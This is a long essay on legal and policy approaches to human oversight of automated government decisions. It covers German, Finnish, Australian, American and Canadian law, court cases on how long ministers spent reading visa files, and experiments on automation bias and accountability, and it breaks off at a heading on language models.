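Ben Green, an American researcher on governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argued that such policies can make things worse.

The policies assume that officials can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green reads the evidence as showing that they mostly can't. If he is right, a human check does little to protect claimants but makes the system easier to defend. A department that wants to use an error-prone program for welfare claims should have to justify using it at all. Promising that an official will check each result seems to settle the matter, creating what Green calls "a false sense of security", and the department can go ahead without improving the program.

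The check also shifts blame to the clerk who clicked. If Pike's refusal turns out to be wrong, the managers who chose the program and set the clerk's workload can say that a human made the final decision. Australia's aged care minister similarly pointed to the human assessors when he defended the algorithm.

Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the kind of decision involved. If the agency planned to rely on human checks, it would also have to produce evidence that they work. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval of this justification. For Pike's program, the department might test the clerks' checks by slipping some wrong refusals into their files and counting how many they caught.

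The claim that oversight only provides cover assumes that it doesn't work. But an aged-care assessor who has spent three hours with an applicant may well notice a bad result, and the power to correct it would then be worth having. Green's proposal can accommodate this, because the agency could produce the evidence. The approval stage is harder to get right. When Australia's parliament approved section 6A, the social security deeming clause, in 2001, it approved computer programs in general, including ones not yet written. Approval would help Pike only if it were specific to the program that refused her, and a parliament has no time to examine every program and update.

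### Germany lets machines decide where there is nothing to judge

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an administrative act to be issued entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of judgment is an authority's room to assess whether a condition is met, in an area where courts largely accept its assessment.

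The equipment issues the act, and the section creates no fiction that an official did. It also largely avoids the question of whether a deemed decision comes with a deemed opinion, because a machine may act only where the result doesn't depend on an official's choice. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, say the intended benefit is that civil servants can concentrate on unusual cases and on tasks that need judgment and empathy.

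A rule like this would have stopped the program from deciding Pike's original claim, which was discretionary. It would allow a computer to impose Britain's fixed £100 penalty for a late tax return, but not a penalty of whatever amount an officer thinks appropriate.

The protection depends on the underlying statute giving officials discretion, and a legislature that wants to automate a decision can remove that discretion first. Australia's aged-care classification would probably satisfy that part of the German test, because the rules leave the delegate no choice about the result. The German section also has no requirements for testing or correcting a system, so those duties have to come from other laws.

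Australia's disability insurance bill would instead keep the discretion and let a computer exercise it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the "evaluative determinations" the bill would let computers make include "a discretion being exercised".

### Finland starts from a tax dispute

The Nordic Council of Ministers (2024) recounts that Finland's tax and social security authorities had been automating decisions for years, although no law specifically allowed it. In November 2019 the deputy parliamentary ombudsman found the tax authority's practice unlawful because it had no legal basis. In one case from that period, the system sent a taxpayer automatic queries that failed to clear up a contradiction about the type of tax. It then charged him again for tax he had already paid, with a 20 per cent increase, and he had to request a correction to get this reversed.

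A further difficulty was that Finland's constitution makes officials personally answerable for what they do in office, including under the criminal law, and it is hard to say which official is answerable when a program decides. An Australian-style deeming clause wouldn't have helped much, because few people would accept convicting the head of the tax authority of an offence committed only by legal fiction.

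Parliament amended two Acts instead, with effect from 1 May 2023. Under the first amendment, published in Swedish by Finlex as *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), an authority may let a program finish a case without human approval only if nothing in the case needs individual assessment, or if an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do. The program must follow rules that a person drew up in advance. This excludes systems that learn their own rules from data, and Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, says it doesn't use such systems for automated decisions.

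The authority must state in each decision whether it was automated and where to find the document that approved the system. The person affected must be able to have the whole decision reconsidered free of charge, and a human must handle the request. The authority doesn't have to offer reconsideration when the program grants what the person asked for and nobody else is involved.

The tax authority, where the problem first arose, has had looser rules since 2024, when a separate law let it and the customs authority automate some requests for reconsideration too. Taxpayers who object to an automated decision may therefore get another automated decision in response, though EU data protection law still entitles them to reach a human. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' account, this law attracted far less attention than the general one, with 27 expert hearings compared with more than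 60.

The other amendment, Finlex's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023), covers documentation and responsibility. An authority must document its rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how the system avoids discrimination, establishes the facts and gives reasons. For at least five years after each decision, the authority must be able to show which rules the program applied and at which stages a person took part. It must also identify who does each of several jobs.

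| Job under the Finnish Act | Whom the authority must identify |
|---|---|
| Checking that the documented rules are lawful | Whoever approved the documents |
| Making sure the system matches those documents before launch | A person it appoints for quality assurance |
| Monitoring results and dealing with errors | A person it appoints for quality control |
| Deciding to put the system into use | Whoever made that decision |

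These people answer for work they have actually done, unlike Australia's Secretary. Public employees who carry out these duties face the same criminal liability as officials, except that they can't be removed from office as a penalty.

The authority must also publish its decision to deploy the system. In October 2024 the KEHA Centre, an agency in Finland's employment administration, published such a decision for the statements it issues to people at the start and end of a job search. Job seekers can read which laws the agency relied on and when it plans to use the system.

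The Finnish rules have a large gap, because they apply only when nobody reviews and approves the result. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, says that a decision drafted by its system and finalised by an officer isn't automated decision-making under the Act. Because a clerk clicked to accept Pike's refusal, the rules probably wouldn't cover the department. An agency could escape the duties by adding a hurried clerk, which is close to the loophole Green describes.

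Authorities also have to judge for themselves which kinds of case need individual assessment. This is a discretionary judgment about whole groups of people, and an authority with a backlog has a reason to decide that fewer cases need it.

### Australia will disclose more

Australian agencies have been reluctant to admit that they automate decisions. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and access to government information, published a review of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions. According to iTnews, only four disclosed on their websites that they used them. Another nine mentioned the practice without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy on how they used it.

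The public seems to want more than that, though the evidence is thin. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a government-wide framework between November 2024 and January 2025. Sixteen of the 20 people who answered its survey thought it very important for the agency to tell them about automation when it gave them the decision. Six respondents had not known that agencies used automation. In mid-2026 the government named the framework as one of five AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge. The framework's stated aim of "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making" doesn't settle whether deeming clauses will remain. Kate Chaney's bill would create a public register of systems without waiting for the framework.

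A narrower duty, covering government agencies and private organisations, starts on 10 December 2026 under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. According to OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, it applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision.

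According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the organisation must then add three things to its privacy policy: the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they substantially help to make. The last item makes the duty wider than Finland's. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty may apply even where a person makes the final decision, so a department could not necessarily avoid it by adding a clerk.

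But the organisation discloses far less than a Finnish authority must. Pike would have to find the department's privacy policy and recognise her claim among the kinds of decisions it lists. Her letter could still go out under the Secretary's name without mentioning a program. The department would then be telling her in the letter that the Secretary had refused her claim, and in the policy that a computer makes such decisions.

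According to Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), the regulator expects people to use the information provided under the duty when they seek access or review under administrative law, discrimination law or industry codes. This assumes they read it in time. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that two of the society's committees asked for guidance on whether the notice reaches those affected. The committees also wanted organisations to tell people whether a decision is reviewable and how long they have to act, which would be more useful to someone who has just lost a payment than a list of data types.

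### Whether anything is lost without a named official

OPC would object to dropping the named official, with good reason. If everyone in a department is responsible for a program, each person can assume that somebody else is watching it.

Finland names people for particular jobs, which seems to address the worry better than naming a department head who controls hundreds of systems. But the names are mostly useful inside the authority. When a decision is automated, Finnish law drops the usual requirement to name a person who can answer questions, so someone refused by a program may learn who approved the program but not whom to call.

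Sweden's tax agency proposed dropping the requirement to name the decision-maker in certain notices, partly because it might hinder automation and partly to protect staff from threats. Erik Nymansson, the chief parliamentary ombudsman, opposed the change in *Yttrande över Skatteverkets promemoria Slopat krav på uppgift om beslutsfattare* (2024). He pointed out that the government could exempt automated decisions and keep the requirement for decisions made by people, and he doubted that removing names would do much to reduce threats. He thought there could be good reasons to name the person who decided, depending on the kind of decision and the interests of the person affected.

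A more technical objection, with particular force in Australia, is that honest labelling would leave Pike worse off if parliament repealed section 6A and put nothing in its place. The department could then argue from *Pintarich* that she had no decision to challenge.

Legislation can prevent this by treating the output as the institution's decision. Britain's section 103 does much the same for HMRC, but it added none of the Finnish duties. An Australian parliament would also have a drafting problem, because a department has no legal personality, so the statute would have to attribute the decision to something else, such as the Commonwealth.

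### One account, counted twice

Suppose Pike applies for a different payment, for which the statute sets a fixed savings limit of $5,000 and leaves no room for judgment. She has $3,100 in savings, but her bank has just merged with another and renumbered its accounts, so the program counts her account twice and refuses her for having $6,200. The German and Finnish limits on scope could both allow a computer to make this decision.

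If the law has only a deeming clause, the refusal counts as the Secretary's decision, and Pike can ask for review. The reviewer looks at her bank statement and grants the payment. If nobody has told the reviewer that a program was involved, the reviewer may take the double counting for a clerk's mistake and investigate no further. The Secretary is legally responsible for every other refusal caused by the merger, but the clause doesn't require anyone to look for them.

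Under the Finnish rules, Pike learns from the letter that a program decided her claim, and a human reconsiders it. She gets her money in much the same way and probably no sooner. The difference is for the bank's other customers. The authority must correct the system without delay, record the error's effects and have someone in charge of dealing with the error. Its records of which rules the program applied should help it find the other refusals. Paying those people is a separate step, because the Act leaves correcting past decisions to other provisions.

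The Australian privacy duty would add little here. Pike could find out that the department uses bank data to decide claims like hers, but not that it had counted her account twice. A new deeming clause could do more if parliament attached the Finnish duties to it. The refusal would still count as the Secretary's, so Pike could have it reviewed. The department would also have to trace how the error affected the bank's other customers, whether or not they complained.

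## How much thought the law demands of human officials

The five views differ partly on what automation takes away. People who insist on a human conclusion, or on a human who can override the computer, tend to assume that officials used to think about the cases they decided. If officials were already signing whatever their staff put in front of them, a program that refuses Joan Pike's benefit claim in the Secretary's name has replaced less human thought than it seems.

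Courts rarely learn how long a clerk spent on a benefit claim, but they have established to the minute how long Australian immigration ministers spent on visa cancellations. Some cancellation powers belong to the minister personally, so officials cannot use them on the minister's behalf. The minister can also use them without first hearing from the visa holder. People who challenge these cancellations can often argue only about whether the minister thought about the case at all.

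### Forty-three minutes for two files

At 4.15 pm on 14 December 2016, the Federal Court set aside a minister's decisions to cancel the visas of two men, Taulahi and Carrascalao, and ordered their immediate release from detention. Both had come to Australia as children, and the minister had linked both to motorcycle gangs. His office had been preparing for this loss, and by 8.25 pm he had cancelled both visas again, before either man was released.

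In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia used emails and text messages to reconstruct the evening on which the minister decided two cases. The department sent about 370 pages on Carrascalao at 7.37 pm and about 330 pages on Taulahi at 7.43 pm. At 7.49 pm one of the minister's staff texted, "I should have it sorted in 40 min". The minister signed the Taulahi decision at 8.18 pm and the Carrascalao decision at 8.25 pm. Allowing five minutes for printing, the judges calculated that he had at most 43 minutes to consider both cases.

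The minister accepted that he had to give each case "proper, genuine and realistic consideration". The judges took this to require an "active intellectual process", a phrase from a 1995 case about a minister who had to consider representations on an Aboriginal heritage site. The decision-maker has to understand and assess what is in the papers, not just have them at hand.

Three judges unanimously held that 43 minutes was too short. The minister had signed, unaltered, the department's 19 pages of draft reasons, which repeatedly described him as having "noted", "accepted" or "considered" something. The judges took those words literally. Each described a state of mind, and forming so many would have taken time. He may have sincerely believed that he had considered everything, but that was not enough. The judges were more confident in their conclusion because neither he nor his chief of staff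 gave evidence. They set both cancellations aside and again ordered the men's release.

The judges rejected a narrower complaint, that the minister had only nominally considered what Carrascalao's solicitor had sent him. Donnelly (2018) finds it paradoxical that a minister who hadn't engaged with the case as a whole could have engaged with particular points in it. The two findings are more compatible than that suggests, because the solicitor's material was short, the department had summarised it, and someone can read a few pages properly in an evening while skimming several hundred others. The burden of proof was also on Carrascalao. Still, the case shows that it is much easier to prove that someone can't have read 700 pages than that they didn't think about three.

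### Eleven minutes, then an hour

Frederick Chetcuti arrived from Malta aged two and served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. Shortly before his sentence ended in 2017, the minister cancelled his visa. The minister later agreed that a court should quash that decision, and his department prepared another.

The Federal Court of Australia case *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) concerned a visa that the minister cancelled on 14 August 2017. Staff put about 130 pages on his desk at 9.16 am, but there was no visa to cancel until a court quashed the first decision. News of the court's order reached his office at 10.14 am, and he signed the cancellation at 10.25 am. The government conceded that 11 minutes would have been too short, but argued that he could have started reading at 9.16 am.

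Nobody from the minister's office said when he had started considering the case. The first judge therefore ruled against Chetcuti, who had no lawyer at that stage and hadn't proved that the minister began late. On appeal, two of the three judges inferred that he had begun after 10.14 am. They relied heavily on the form he signed, which said he had considered all the information "provided by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti. There was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. The majority thought a minister who had read the papers properly would have noticed the mistake. They also held it against him that he hadn't called as a witness the liaison officer in his office, who probably knew when he had begun.

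Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought leftover standard wording did not show how long the minister had spent reading. He seems right about that, because people overlook boilerplate in documents they have otherwise read with care. But the majority had better evidence in the department's advice that the minister could "now" consider the papers, and in the silence of the one witness who could have contradicted it.

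The majority quashed the cancellation on 2 July 2019. The immigration minister cancelled Chetcuti's visa again the same day, after reading the papers for about an hour, about 50 minutes longer than was spent on them the first time. A judge of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Chetcuti's challenge to the second cancellation.

### The High Court's warning

The phrase "active intellectual process" is vague enough that a judge who dislikes a decision could easily conclude that nobody who had really thought about the case would have made it, which would turn judicial review into merits review. The judges in *Carrascalao* acknowledged this danger, and in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022) the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, told other courts to take it seriously.

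*Justice deferred* (Honnery, 2022) describes a case in which a plaintiff who had lost his visa said he would face serious harm if Australia sent him home. An official, acting as the minister's delegate, left that claim aside because the plaintiff could still raise it by applying for a protection visa. A majority of the judges held that the official was allowed to defer the claim, while Justice Edelman dissented in a judgment he titled "A sentence of death".

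The majority accepted that the official had to read, understand and evaluate what the plaintiff had written. But they warned, according to a digest of the case on the legal site Aisles, that labels such as "active intellectual process" could become "a kind of general warrant" for scrutinising the merits of any decision. The effort required depends on things like how long, clear and relevant the person's representations are.

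This makes the test less demanding for long files, but officials must still give short ones some thought. The builder's invoice in Pike's case is one page long, easy to understand, and central to whether she has any money. A clerk with a duty to consider her claim might fulfil that duty in a few minutes, but probably not by clicking to accept a refusal without opening the file.

The High Court's approach also makes it harder to tell why a decision-maker's written reasons omit a point. Federal Court judges reasoned in 2023 that the decision-maker may never have noticed the point, or may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. Only the failure to notice is an error of this kind, and the omission alone doesn't show which happened.

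### Signing what the department wrote

A minister doesn't have to write the reasons for a decision. In another appeal to the Federal Court of Australia in 2017, the evidence was that somebody else had drafted the minister's reasons for a series of decisions up to March 2016, and that he had signed them without change. The challenger argued that the minister hadn't decided personally, but the court dismissed the appeal.

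In *McQueen* (2024), the High Court went further and held that a minister who must decide personally can generally rely on a departmental summary without reading every document. The law attributes the department's knowledge to the minister, along with its mistakes, so a bad summary can still invalidate a decision. This applies the Carltona idea to decisions that a statute requires the minister to make personally.

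The Federal Court of Australia's *Farrugia v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2026) shows what this allows. Kevin Farrugia came to Australia from Malta as a baby and had convictions for firearms offences, kidnapping and drug trafficking. A tribunal restored his visa, but an assistant minister cancelled it again in March 2025. The department had given the assistant minister more than 900 pages. He recorded that he had spent 1 hour and 58 minutes on them, using a form that stated he had "read and considered all of the material".

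Farrugia's lawyers argued that the decision-maker could not have read all the documents in the time available. In the reasons he signed, he stated only that he had "had regard to" them. From this, Justice Neskovcin inferred that he had read the department's submission and its draft reasons but not every attachment. She held that this was enough because the draft reasons were detailed and worked as a summary, and she dismissed the case in August 2026.

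| Decision | Pages supplied | Longest time available or recorded | Time per page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrascalao and Taulahi, 2016 | About 700 | 43 minutes | Under 4 seconds | Set aside |
| Chetcuti, 2017 | About 130 | 11 minutes, on the majority's finding | About 5 seconds | Set aside |
| Farrugia, 2025 | Over 900 | 1 hour 58 minutes | Under 8 seconds | Upheld |

Eight seconds a page is also too fast to read a psychologist's report. Farrugia's case differs from the others mostly in how much of the file the minister needed to read. In *Chetcuti* the government's lawyer expressly declined to argue that a summary would be enough. In *Carrascalao* the two submissions and two sets of draft reasons came to about 41 pages, which the minister would have had to read at roughly a page a minute. The judges thought that too fast for decisions this serious, and courts still treat the case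 as good law. But a minister who could show today that he had read those 41 pages carefully would have a better argument than the minister had in 2017.

This supports the suspicion that automation removes less human judgment than it seems to, at least among senior officials. A minister can lawfully end someone's residence in Australia after 50 years by reading one document and signing another, both written by someone else.

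But somebody did write the reasons in Farrugia's case. They record that he had been off drugs since 2019, that a psychologist rated his risk of reoffending as moderate, and that he feared meeting the man who had abused him as a child and now lived in Malta. A person in the department had evidently gone through the file and found these things. When a program refuses Pike's claim, nobody has done this. If these cases are typical, the main loss from automation is the attention of a junior official whose name wouldn't have been on the letter, since the Secretary was never going to read the claim.

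These cases can't show how much attention junior officials usually paid, because they involve a few grave powers, people with a strong reason to sue, and unusually good records. Overloaded clerks may normally have given each file little attention long before their offices used computer programs.

### A letter the minister never saw

Relying on drafts is risky for the government, because the minister adopts whatever account the draft gives of the minister's own thinking. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pihama v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2026), a New Zealander with a history of drug use had persuaded a tribunal to restore his visa. His evidence included a letter from a counsellor at a state drug and alcohol service, describing seven sessions and his plans for staying off drugs.

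The minister cancelled the visa again in September 2024, signing the department's draft reasons unchanged. The reasons summarised the letter and gave its location as "Attachment Z", but it wasn't there or anywhere else in the minister's papers. The government replied that the minister had seen the tribunal's short account of the letter, and that the reasons referred only to that account.

Justice Vandongen disagreed. He found that the minister had falsely, though not deliberately, claimed to have considered the letter. It was illogical to treat a document as relevant and claim to have weighed it without having seen it. Because the letter was recent, independent and more positive than the tribunal's summary, there was a realistic possibility that reading it would have changed the result. The judge quashed the cancellation in May 2026.

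Together with *Farrugia*, this gives ministers a slightly odd incentive. A minister who admits to relying on a summary is fairly safe, but one who claims to have considered a particular document needs to have had that document. This may make the records more honest, but it doesn't require anyone to read more.

### Another man's family

Caroline Puru moved from New Zealand to Australia at 16 and lost her visa in January 2025 because of her criminal record. She asked a tribunal to restore it. In its reasons for refusing, the tribunal wrote that she had been guilty of five counts of sexually touching another person, that "he" conceded failing the character test, and that her immediate family included a stepmother and two stepbrothers. None of this was true of her; it came from the case of a man called Abbas, which the same tribunal member had decided about two months earlier.

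In *Puru v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia concluded that the member had probably used the Abbas decision as a template, deleting some paragraphs and inserting Puru's details into others. The last page of Puru's decision listed the lawyers from Abbas's hearing, though Puru had represented herself.

The government called these typing errors and pointed out that much of the decision described Puru correctly. Justice Abraham accepted that tribunals decide many cases and may reuse standard paragraphs about the law. But this member had also reused the weighing of the factors from Abbas's case. The concluding paragraph there referred to Abbas's sexual offences against a minor and then to the "very serious nature" of his offences. For Puru, the member deleted the sentence about the minor, changed "he" to "she", and kept the conclusion. Only one of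 Puru's offences, a robbery from 2001, could fairly be called very serious. The paragraph also misstated the government's policy on how to weigh the factors, and Puru's decision repeated that legal error.

Justice Abraham couldn't be satisfied that the member had brought an independent mind to the case, and she allowed Puru's application in July 2026. The decision is important for automation, although no computer decided anything, because it treats applying a judgment about one person to another as a failure to do the job. A program that compares everyone's savings with $5,000 also applies a judgment that someone formed earlier about other people. But the tribunal had a statutory duty to review Puru's case afresh, and whether Pike's department has a similar duty depends on its own statute.

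The member also left evidence, through bad luck or carelessness. If Abbas had been a woman with a robbery conviction, Puru might never have noticed. A language model can fit the wording to each person, so reasons written by one would probably contain fewer such clues.

### The American rule

American law sets a requirement at least as strict but makes it very hard to enforce. In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that if this was true, they hadn't had the full hearing that the statute promised. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, and the person who made the decision didn't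 have to listen to it in person, but did have to consider it.

The agents then got to question the Secretary. He said he had dipped into the roughly 10,000 pages of testimony to get their drift, read the written arguments and talked to his staff. This was respectable by the standards of the Australian cases. In 1938 the Supreme Court accepted that he had done enough thinking, but struck down his order because the agents never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case.

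The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, after lawyers had again questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because nobody may cross-examine judges about how they reached a verdict, and he thought officials deserved the same respect. American courts have since allowed some exceptions, mainly for cases with a strong showing of bad faith or where the official left no record of the reasons.

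The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other. The 1936 ruling sets out what the official must do, and the 1941 ruling limits how anyone may find out whether the official did it. Together they leave a duty that an official can usually breach without anyone finding out. The argument for accepting this is practical. If every disappointed applicant could question the decision-maker, senior officials would spend their time in court and learn to write down as little as possible.

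Australia has no such bar, but in practice ministers there almost never give evidence either. Judges sympathise, since a minister who had to defend each decision in person would have little time for anything else. Australian courts will still examine emails and draw conclusions from a minister's failure to give evidence.

### Chinook

The Canadian cases most closely resemble that of the clerk who clicks. Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process large numbers of visa applications. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes it as a tool built on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the main case system in a more convenient form and helps officers prepare reasons. The department says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

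In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that artificial intelligence had decided his case through Chinook. Justice Brown found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He added that whether a decision is reasonable doesn't depend on the use of artificial intelligence. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook let officers produce notes too fast for a fair assessment. He lost because he couldn't show that the tool had made the officer overlook anything.

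Later applicants got the same answer. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), as described by Mondaq, the applicant pointed out that the officer had decided quickly and had given her relatives nearly identical reasons. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying, and it dismissed her other concerns as speculation. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the applicant argued that using Chinook should cancel the usual presumption that an officer has considered the evidence. The court found no proof that the officer had used Chinook, and said that in any case a challenger would need "clear evidence" that Chinook had made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

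It isn't obvious where an applicant would find that evidence. The Mondaq commentator imagines hiring a computer expert and questioning the officer, which would cost far more than most visitor visa applications are worth.

Some applicants have won without relying on arguments about the software. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that seemed to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had hardly responded to a student's detailed explanation of her plans. Justice Grammond didn't find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a tool which gives the officer a truncated view of an application may lead to an unreasonable decision. The court reached a similar result in *Mehrara* (2024), where the officer doubted that a study plan made sense without addressing the evidence that it did.

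Canadian courts are therefore judging the reasons an officer gives, not the thinking behind them. This has advantages, because an applicant can see the reasons and a court doesn't have to guess what went on in an office overseas. But it catches thoughtlessness only when the written reasons reveal it, so an officer who considered nothing and signed a sensible paragraph would pass.

### Why so few challengers can prove it

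Nobody can observe an official thinking, so courts rely on indirect evidence, such as the times on emails and signatures, drafts that come back unchanged, and reasons that describe the wrong person or the wrong documents. If someone who could have explained this evidence doesn't testify, a judge may draw an unfavorable inference more confidently. But there must already be some evidence for that inference, because a witness's silence can't fill a gap.

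The starting assumptions favour the official. In Australia the challenger carries the burden of proof, and judges won't lightly find that a minister failed to think. A signed statement that the minister considered everything is some evidence that the minister did, although other evidence can rebut it. The Canadian presumption has a similar effect, as does the presumption of regularity that Pintarich's lawyers tried to use against the tax office.

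*Carrascalao* and *Chetcuti* were exceptional because the challengers had both a fixed starting point and a signature with a time on it. A court order fixed the starting point, since the minister couldn't cancel a visa until a judge had quashed the previous cancellation. In *Carrascalao*, some of the emails came out only because the Chief Justice had demanded to know why officials hadn't released the two men as ordered. In an ordinary case, the file sits in an office for weeks, and nobody outside can tell whether an official spent an hour on it or ten seconds.

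Software could change that, because a case system can record when a clerk opened a file, which documents the clerk looked at and how many seconds passed before the click. Those records would give Pike better evidence than Chetcuti had, but only if the agency keeps them and hands them over. In *Mehrara* the applicants complained that the department had deleted the material Chinook generated. According to Karas and Asadi, the court thought that routinely deleting this material might not be best practice, but decided that it could review the refusal without it.

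## Does naming a responsible official make anyone think?

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel wants a natural person to be responsible for every automated decision. One possible benefit is that people take more care over things they have to answer for. Psychologists have tested versions of this claim for decades.

In the case of Joan Pike, the fictional claimant, the Secretary and the clerk might each behave differently. The Secretary never sees Pike's claim, so naming the Secretary could help Pike only indirectly, for example by prompting the Secretary to have the program tested. The clerk, who must approve each refusal, could open the builder's invoice and catch the mistake in Pike's claim. Nearly all the experiments put people in a position like the clerk's, so they are much better evidence about clerks than about department heads.

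### Missing what the computer misses

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In an experiment for NASA that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students steered a simulated plane while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced when something needed a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments never were.

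The aid did not report six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments showed were wrong. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when it was right 94 per cent of the time. So people can doubt a machine in general and still fail to check it in a particular case, as a clerk who distrusts the program might when it refuses Pike.

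The aid improved the students' overall performance: those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency could reasonably want that improvement, but would be wrong to count on its staff to catch the remaining errors. Adding a second person may not help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the aid missed.

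*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 ethics article, distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't look at readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clerk who never opens the invoice shows the weak kind, and making that clerk answerable might help if it leads them to open it. It is less clear that this would help a clerk who has read the invoice and still assumes the program is right.

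### Expecting to explain yourself

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability directly in 2000, using a similar flight task. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarises the finding that accountable participants missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. The improvement came when students had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This matters for government offices because making a clerk explain every Friday how many files are still waiting is also a form of accountability, but it would not help Pike.

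A 2017 experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. Supporters of naming an official would hope for roughly this result, since it suggests that accountable people compensate for an unreliable aid. But the sample was small, and the students had only one short task to concentrate on.

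The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots using airline-style automation in 1998. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Pilots who felt more responsible also checked more, but this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check. The researchers found the pattern after the experiment and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable, so it could equally be that careful pilots do both. The experimenter's instructions may have had no detectable effect because pilots already answer to their airline and their regulator. The same could be true of a clerk who already has a supervisor, or of a department head who already answers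 to a minister.

Wilkins noticed that earlier experiments had a researcher in the room acting as an authority figure, whereas officials usually work without one. He had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data.

The two groups differed significantly on three of his eleven measures: how much they shared, their own scores and the automated partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins cautiously concluded that accountability can affect behaviour without an authority figure present. I'd be more cautious, because with eleven measures and 40 people some differences could easily be luck. The comparison group also had a reason to take the game less seriously, because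 they thought nobody was recording it.

Even if one accepts all the favourable results, they come from participants who expected to explain their own choices, soon, to someone they could picture. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A clerk approving refusals in the third year of the job is in a very different position from a student who expects an interview in twenty minutes, and the Secretary's position differs even more.

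### Who is going to ask

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999. They found that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn they will have to answer for a decision before they make up their minds, and when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares more about how people reached a decision than about whether it turned out well.

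Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), an American magazine for public servants, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said the forms that do improve it must be carefully designed, so that people respect whoever will question them and don't feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

Thinking is hard work, and people look for ways to avoid it. If they know what their audience wants, it is easy to give them that. If they have already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending the commitment. They start to anticipate objections and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning only when neither shortcut is available.

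Pike's clerk probably knows what the audience, a supervisor, wants. The supervisor wants the sixty waiting files cleared, and perhaps wants similar claims to get similar answers. Making the clerk more accountable to that supervisor could make the clerk click faster. The conditions would be much closer to those Lerner and Tetlock describe if a reviewer who hadn't seen the program's recommendations picked a few files at random each week and asked the clerk to talk through them.

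Some legal scholars worry that responsibility can even make officials more likely to follow a computer's advice. A judge who releases a defendant against that advice will have to explain the decision if the defendant commits another crime, while a judge who follows it can blame the computer. Survey experiments in the United States did not find that the public blames judges in this way. But officials act on the blame they expect, and a clerk might well expect less blame for a mistake if the program had recommended it.

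The software's design can also work against the law. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that automated decision aids may weaken their users' sense of responsibility. If accepting the computer's refusal takes one click and rejecting it takes three screens and a written explanation, the clerk will learn which answer the department expects.

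### Language models and other AI advice

Experiments on recent AI systems have mostly tested the effects of what people see on the screen, not of who is responsible. They still show how hard the clerk's job is, even for someone who is trying.

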